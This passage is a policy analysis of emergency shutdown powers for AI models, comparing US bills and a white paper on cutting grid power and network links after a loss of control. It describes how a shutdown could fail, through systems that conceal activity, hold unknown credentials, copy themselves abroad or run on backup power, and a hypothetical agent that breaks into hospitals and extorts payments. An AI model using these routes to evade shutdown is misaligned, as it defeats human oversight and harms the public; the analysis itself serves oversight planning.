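President Trump's administration has not asked Congress for a shutdown power. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Officials could not use it to force Heron's developer to suspend Heron, even if the developer had signed it.

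Emil Michael, of the White House task force on AI, claims the government's existing tools are sufficient. The June export order against Anthropic is some evidence for this, since it worked within hours, but such an order would not reliably stop an American attacker.

States are also suing under existing law. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an injunction against further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards, according to Mowshowitz. They also want the court to forbid the creation of models capable of recursive self-improvement until the company can ensure their alignment with human values. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents. If the eight states won, a judge would halt part of a frontier developer's work without any new statute. But the states would first have to show that OpenAI probably broke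 a law, and they are responding to past incidents rather than an emergency in progress.

### A real danger and a false alarm

Suppose again that Heron runs only on its developer's servers. At nine on a Friday night, police arrest a member of a group that is making a pathogen. His messages show that the others are using Heron to solve the last technical problem and plan to release the pathogen on Sunday. Nobody knows which accounts they use, so the developer can't stop them by closing their accounts. It thinks the messages are fantasy and refuses to suspend Heron.

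Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could skip the usual notice because of the imminent danger and order Heron shut down that night. California's proposal could work just as fast, since the developer has already refused to act. The SAFE AI Act's standard would also cover this case, if its emergency authority lets an official act alone.

Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to find a judge and perhaps an evaluator. It might get an order by Saturday morning if both were available and the judge was willing to issue it before hearing from the developer. If the judge scheduled a hearing for Monday, the order would come too late. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security might have to wait for a covered incident, because nobody is ill yet and Heron has not hidden anything or resisted a shutdown.

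Now suppose the police have misread the messages. The man arrested is writing a thriller with two friends, and Heron's answers contain nothing that isn't in an ordinary textbook. Several hospitals have built Heron into their work.

A judge who heard from the developer's biologists would probably refuse to stop Heron. Even if she had issued an order on Friday after hearing only the government, the developer could normally ask her to cancel it within days. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the developer could apply for a hearing immediately, but the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. He ought to lift the order sooner if he recognizes the mistake, but he may be slow to do so after announcing a catastrophe. California's order would stay in force until the court case ended, however long that took. The AI Kill Switch Act would protect the developer better at first, because a thriller is not a covered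 incident. But if Homeland Security issued an order anyway, the order would not expire.

To compare these delays using invented numbers, suppose that each day without Heron costs its developer and customers $200 million, and that going to a judge first takes 12 hours. Shutting Heron down without waiting for the judge then costs an extra $100 million. If the threatened harm is $1 billion, the minimum in several of these proposals, this is worthwhile when there is more than a 10 percent chance that an immediate shutdown would prevent the harm but one 12 hours later would not. If the pathogen could kill 5,000 people and each death counts as a $10 million loss, the harm is $50 billion and the threshold falls to 0.2 percent.

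A mistaken order that lasted 30 days would cost $6 billion on the same assumptions. Mistakes under the FRONTIER Act would be this expensive because no judge can look at the facts for weeks, not because an official acts first. The law could let the official stop the model immediately and have the order lapse after, say, three days unless a judge confirmed it. A false alarm would then cost about $600 million. That is still a lot of money, but a government that never risks a false alarm will act too late in some real emergencies.

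This combination would also address part of Anthropic's concern about abuse. An official could still threaten to take a model offline on the day of its release, and three days offline would harm the developer. But the official would soon have to show evidence to a judge outside the department that wanted the order, so an unfounded threat would be much less effective. The judge would need technical help and access to classified material, and might defer too readily to an official who warned of mass deaths. Putting the burden of proof on the government, as the FRONTIER Act does at its own hearing, would make such deference less likely.

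The power to order a shutdown doesn't help if officials learn about the danger too late. Both Anthropic's draft and the July FRONTIER Act give an evaluator 72 hours to report an imminent risk. An evaluator that discovered the group's plan on Friday night could lawfully wait until Monday to tell Commerce, a day after the pathogen's release. Congress could fix this by requiring an immediate phone call and allowing three days for the written report.

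### The proposals compared

The table uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act. Dashes in the SAFE AI Act column mark points that Bureau of AI's summary omits.

| | California report | Anthropic's AEGIS draft | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act outline | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | An imminent catastrophic threat that the company has not contained | An imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a listed cause | An imminent catastrophic risk, with similar harm thresholds | A serious and immediate danger | A covered incident that has already occurred |
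| Who decides? | State officials | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The Secretary of Commerce | – | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| What must stop? | Whatever is necessary, with a full shutdown as the last resort | The model's release or use, including internal use | All or part of development, deployment or internal use | The dangerous model | Access, inference or the whole system, in proportion to the incident |
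| How fast? | Immediately | Once the judge rules | On receipt, with a timeline for compliance | – | As soon as practicable |
| Who reviews it? | A court, while the order stays in force | The judge, before the order takes effect | Commerce, then the federal courts in Washington | – | Homeland Security and the D.C. Circuit |
| When does it end? | When the state lifts it or a court overturns it | When the court decides | After 45 days if provisional, or 90 if final and not renewed | – | No end date |

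## Whether a shutdown order could be carried out in time

The proposals of late 2026 disagree about who should order a shutdown, but most assume that the company receiving the order can stop the model. It usually can, but if it can't, officials have to find the company that runs the hardware and get it to act, or cut the hardware's network connections or electricity.

Colgan and colleagues studied cutting an AI system's power as a last resort in a white paper that Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab published on 28 October 2026. They conclude that if a system escaped control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its power quickly. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site because its computers are affecting people thousands of miles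 away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but it could come too late.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 RAND report by Somani, Friedman, Wu and colleagues, defines loss of control as "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The white paper uses this definition, which excludes the Friday-night attack on water systems because a person is directing Heron. Colgan and colleagues set aside misuse and ordinary malfunctions because in those cases someone is responsible and officials can order that person to act. After a loss of control, the person nominally responsible may be unable to do anything, or may not know anything is wrong.

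### Six responses, from monitoring to cutting the power

The white paper arranges the possible responses in six steps. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most expensive. In this table, a "deployer" is a company that runs a model, whether or not it built the model.

| Rung | Who acts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer or deployer | Nobody is watching closely enough, or the system conceals its activity |
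| 2. Disconnect the system voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud company | The system has accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on hardware that the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, the exchanges where networks meet, and the data center operator | Officials must reach many private companies, using legal powers that are ill-suited, untested or both |
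| 6. Cut off grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

Most shutdown bills concern the third rung. Colgan and colleagues give four reasons the higher rungs might fail: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the system has compromised the developer's own controls, or people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A legal order mainly addresses unwillingness, though it also helps with disagreement because the law names an official who decides. It doesn't help if a company wants to stop its model but can't. The white paper adds that a capable system might cause several of these failures at once, so it would be unwise to treat them as independent.

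### Powers over electricity

States have traditionally regulated electricity sales to end users, including very large ones, according to Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy. A utility generally has to serve every customer that pays, and its approved terms of service list the reasons it may disconnect a customer, such as unpaid bills or dangerous equipment. Those reasons do not normally include an attack that the customer's computers are carrying out on a hospital in another state. A state utility commission could add that reason, but commissions usually change terms only after notice and a hearing. If a utility cut off a data center because an official requested it by phone, the operator and the businesses that depend on the data center could sue.

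The main federal emergency power is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the Department of Energy order temporary connections and the generation and delivery of electricity during a war or emergency. The department interprets "emergency" broadly. According to *The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, the department used the section for a Michigan power plant that state and federal regulators had already found unnecessary. But because the section is about supplying electricity, the department would have to argue that its authority to order deliveries also lets it forbid them before it could use the section to cut off a data center.

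The department already uses section 202(c) to take data centers off the grid, but not to stop their computers. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that these orders previously let power plants run at full capacity in extreme weather, and that the department now also lets grid operators direct large customers to use their own backup generators. An October 2026 order let PJM Interconnection, which manages the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia, tell data centers to switch to backup generation until 16 October, according to The National's *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (2026). Such an order frees electricity for other customers while the data center keeps running, so it would not help shut down Heron.

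Other rules and proposals deal with power shortages. Value the Markets' *US electric grids under pressure from energy-hungry data centers are changing strategy* describes a Texas bill that calls for standards on when utilities must disconnect big users in a power emergency. PJM proposed making data centers use their generators when supplies run dangerously low, according to Slashdot's *US Grid Operator PJM Proposes Forcing Data Center Off Grid During Emergencies*. AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* recommends that cities reserve the right to shut off a data center's power during events such as heat waves.

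A legislature could fairly easily extend rules of this kind to AI emergencies, since the utility would already have the equipment and procedures for disconnecting a large customer. But even the rules on shortages are contentious. *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reports that regulators rejected a plan to make data centers bear more of the burden.

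Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2015, may offer a narrow exception to the white paper's conclusion. If the President identifies a "grid security emergency", the Secretary of Energy can order owners, operators and users of critical electric infrastructure to take emergency measures, without notice or a hearing. The emergency has to threaten the grid itself, for example through a malicious act that uses electronic communications, so section 215A would not apply if an AI system were attacking only hospitals. If the system were attacking power plants, the Secretary could plausibly order a utility to disconnect the data center where it ran. The center's operator might argue that an act with no human behind it isn't "malicious".

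In a large enough disaster, officials might act first and defend themselves later. American courts have sometimes excused officials who destroyed property to prevent an imminent public disaster. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), the California Supreme Court held that San Francisco's chief magistrate owed no damages for blowing up a house to stop a fire from spreading. This defense protects officials afterward, but it does not oblige a utility to cooperate during the emergency. Colgan and colleagues accept that people might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency. Their argument rests on a less extreme case, in which officials can identify the hardware running a moderately capable system but no developer can shut the system down.

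### When data centers lost the grid and kept running

The white paper lists five reasons an order to cut power could fail, including the difficulty of locating the right hardware, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. On backup power, it cites two recent events in which data centers kept running after losing their grid connection. These were presumably two disturbances in northern Virginia, which has the world's densest concentration of data centers.

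On 10 July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line made 60 data centers switch to backup power, removing 1.5 gigawatts of demand from the grid. They stayed on backup for hours, according to ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей* (2026). The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory standards for the grid, investigated and found that some data centers' equipment switched to backup after three disturbances within a minute and stayed there until staff reconnected it by hand.

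The larger event came on 22 July 2026, when equipment failed on a line owned by the utility Dominion Energy. Early reports put the lost demand at just over 3 gigawatts. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) gives a later figure of 3.8 gigawatts and describes the event as the largest of its kind in PJM's history. Dominion stressed that it had not disconnected anyone. *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning* (The Energy News Beat, 2026) reports that the data centers' own controls had moved them to backup power very briefly.

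These events are good evidence that losing grid power does not stop a data center. They are weaker evidence of how long one could keep running, because grid power was available again before any operator's fuel ran low. Operators commonly store enough diesel for a day or more and arrange deliveries, so if the government ordered only the utility to cut power, the data center might not shut down for days.

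Officials could also forbid the operator to run its generators, but an operator that would obey that order could switch off the servers instead. Cutting grid power is therefore most useful when the operator refuses to act or nobody can reach it, and in those cases the generators will probably keep running.

A sudden disconnection can also affect other people. In July 2026, for example, lights flickered for about ten minutes from Chicago to Boston and as far south as Miami. One data center uses far less than 3 gigawatts, so disconnecting it would normally be safe for the grid. The danger grows if officials can't identify the right building and consider disconnecting a whole district.

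Regulators have responded by trying to keep data centers connected. PJM is considering "ride-through" standards, which would require large customers to stay on the grid during brief disturbances. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, expects mandatory rules soon. Such a rule could include an exception for an emergency order. It is not settled how far NERC's authority extends to data centers, so the campaign group Public Citizen has asked federal regulators to clarify it. Grid operators may also lack basic information, because a NERC working group found that some data centers share too little about when they switch to backup power, according to E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*.

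### Powers over networks

Cutting a data center's internet connections would leave its computers running but could stop them from affecting anyone outside. A large data center usually has connections from several carriers, so officials would need all of them to cooperate. Officials would have to rely on voluntary help or go to court unless the President could proclaim a war or threat of war and use section 606 of the Communications Act.

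Courts have occasionally acted fast against criminal networks. In April 2011 a federal judge in Connecticut let the government take over the servers that controlled Coreflood, a program criminals had installed on a huge number of computers to steal bank details. The judge also let the government send infected computers in the United States a command to stop running the program. The government did not need to identify the criminals first, because it sued thirteen unnamed people for fraud and illegal interception.

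Coreflood shows that a judge can authorize something very like a remote shutdown before anyone has identified the culprits. But in that case, the government could allege that some human was committing fraud. If nobody was directing an AI system, the government would have to sue a company connected with it and explain which law that company had broken.

### A licensed model on leased hardware

The white paper's main example combines most of these problems. Suppose the model is Heron, and its developer has never published the weights but licenses them to a mid-sized firm. The firm fine-tunes Heron into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity at a colocation data center, which rents out space, power and network connections to many customers. The license limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the agent or the hardware it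 runs on.

Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It begins extracting payments described as consulting fees. The firm's own monitoring shows nothing wrong.

| Recipient of an order | What it could stop | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Heron's developer | Its own copies of Heron and new licenses | It has no control over the agent |
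| The firm | The agent | It may not believe or understand the warning |
| The data center operator | All the firm's machines there | It may want a court order first |
| The network companies | The connections that each one carries | Every company has to act |
| The utility | Grid power to the whole building | The backup generators and the other customers |

Ordering the developer to act would achieve very little here, although most shutdown bills mainly target developers. SB 1047 would have had the same weakness, because it covered only copies "controlled by" a developer. An order under the July version of the FRONTIER Act would by default cover the firm's fine-tuned version. But to bind the firm itself, the Secretary of Commerce would have to argue that a licensee acts together with the developer. That argument is weaker for the firm than for a cloud partner that sells access to Heron, because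 the developer plays no part in running the firm's agent.

The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not cover the firm either, since a mid-sized company is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from the system. California's proposed containment protocols would include cloud providers, but that would help only if the state also included colocation operators, which may never know what model a customer is running.

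In the example, the firm is the best recipient of a shutdown order. It has not refused to do anything, and a call from the FBI with evidence from several hospitals might be enough to get it to stop the agent. Its lawyers would also point out that it could no longer claim ignorance if it kept running the agent after such a call.

If nobody at the firm answers, the data center operator is the next best choice. It can switch off the firm's machines whatever their power source, including backup generators, and leave other customers running. Colocation contracts commonly let an operator suspend a customer whose equipment is harming others. An operator might still hesitate because a mistaken suspension could lead to a lawsuit, so a court order would protect the operator as well as require it to act.

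Investigators might get that order through criminal procedure. A magistrate judge can approve a search warrant by telephone, including one to seize computers that somebody has used to commit a crime. Hundreds of break-ins followed by demands for money would at first look like ordinary crime to investigators, who would not know that no human was behind them. Once there is a warrant, the All Writs Act is more useful than in the Friday-night case. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court used it to uphold an order requiring a telephone company to help investigators install a device that recorded the numbers a suspect dialed. A judge could similarly order the data center operator to help disconnect the firm's machines.

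This fits the white paper's view that a forced shutdown would realistically go through the courts. Investigators would still need to trace the attacks to the right building before asking for a warrant. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites that could run a model are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could produce one. An official who knows every large training center in the country might not know about this firm's data center.

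### Copies abroad and downloaded copies

Whether a shutdown order works depends more on who controls the server than on where it is. If an American developer runs a copy of its model in Dublin, a US court can order the company to switch it off. If a Japanese company runs the model under license on its own servers, the order would work only if the developer's contract lets it cut off the licensee. If a stranger in another country has downloaded the weights, the developer has no control over that copy, and a US court usually has no jurisdiction over the person.

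Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said in November that AI systems can run on computing power outside US jurisdiction, so emergency shutdowns can fix the problem "to some extent, but not completely", according to NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*.

American officials could ask the other country's government for help. The treaties they would normally use are for collecting evidence and extraditing suspects, and a formal request can take months. Members of the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, keep contact points open at all hours, but the foreign official would still need a power under local law. In Britain, that power might come from emergency regulations. In the European Union, the Commission could order Heron's developer to withdraw the model from the market, but this would not affect somebody running a downloaded copy at home.

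The President could also use IEEPA to forbid Americans to deal with the foreign company hosting the copy. IEEPA suits this case better than a domestic one because the threat comes from abroad. The order might persuade a company that needs American customers or suppliers to shut the copy down, but it would not itself shut the copy down.

Users in the United States who have downloaded a model are within the jurisdiction of its courts, but the government would have to find and sue each of them. A court "cannot lawfully enjoin the world at large", as the appeals judge Learned Hand wrote in 1930. Congress could make it a crime to run a particular set of weights, which would deter businesses and most ordinary users. But the law would take time to pass, and the police would have to enforce it one computer at a time.

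Where a shutdown order can't stop these copies, society has to rely mostly on preparation. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Gruetzemacher separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Shutdown orders can help only with the first kind. For the second, he recommends investing immediately in making society less vulnerable to such a system. In a November 2025 paper for RAND, Vermeer examined three drastic ways of countering an AI system that has spread around the world, including a global internet shutdown, and found none of them reliable.

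### Whether anyone has practiced

In June 2024, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA ran what it called the government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists from agencies and companies met at a Microsoft office in Virginia and talked through their response to a simulated attack involving an AI system. They practiced sharing information and coordinating, but did not practice delivering a shutdown order to a data center or confirming that the right machines had stopped.

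Every two years, NERC also runs GridEx, a large exercise in which utilities and officials respond to simulated attacks on the grid. Its purpose is to keep electricity flowing, so a utility that does well in GridEx might still not know which official could lawfully tell it to disconnect a data center, or how to check that the instruction was genuine.

An exercise based on the white paper's example would be fairly cheap. A duty judge, an FBI office, a colocation operator and a utility could spend a day finding out how long it takes to identify a customer's machines, approve a warrant and switch the machines off. They could do this without disconnecting a real hospital, and they would probably discover mundane problems, such as an emergency number that nobody answers at night.

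### Would most emergencies be easier?

The white paper arguably concentrates on an unusual case. Most frontier models run on servers controlled by their developers or a few large cloud companies, which would normally want to stop a dangerous system. The evidence from 2026 largely supports this. Anthropic took two models offline within hours of a legal order it disagreed with, and OpenAI paused training without any order. If future emergencies resemble these, a good list of company contacts and a clear legal standard will matter more than new powers over electricity.

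But a willing developer may still not know that it needs to act. After Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in, OpenAI took five days to say that its own models were responsible. During that time, even an official with full emergency powers might not have known which company to order to act. This was a relatively easy case, because OpenAI was cooperative and ran the models itself.

The unusual cases may also cause a large share of the damage, so they can be worth preparing for even if they are rare. As an invented example, suppose that nine emergencies out of ten involve a cooperative company that can stop its model, and that the tenth does ten times as much harm as each of the others because it lasts much longer. The tenth then accounts for slightly more than half of the total harm.

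The reply is a strong argument against spending much effort on the power grid, because a utility can cut off only a whole building, and the building has generators. It is a weaker argument against extending shutdown laws to data center operators. Congress could require each operator to have someone reachable at all hours, record which machines belong to which customer, and be able to switch off one customer's machines under a valid order. Operators already do much of this for billing and repairs, so the requirement would be cheap. These measures would help in the white paper's example even if Heron's developer could do nothing.
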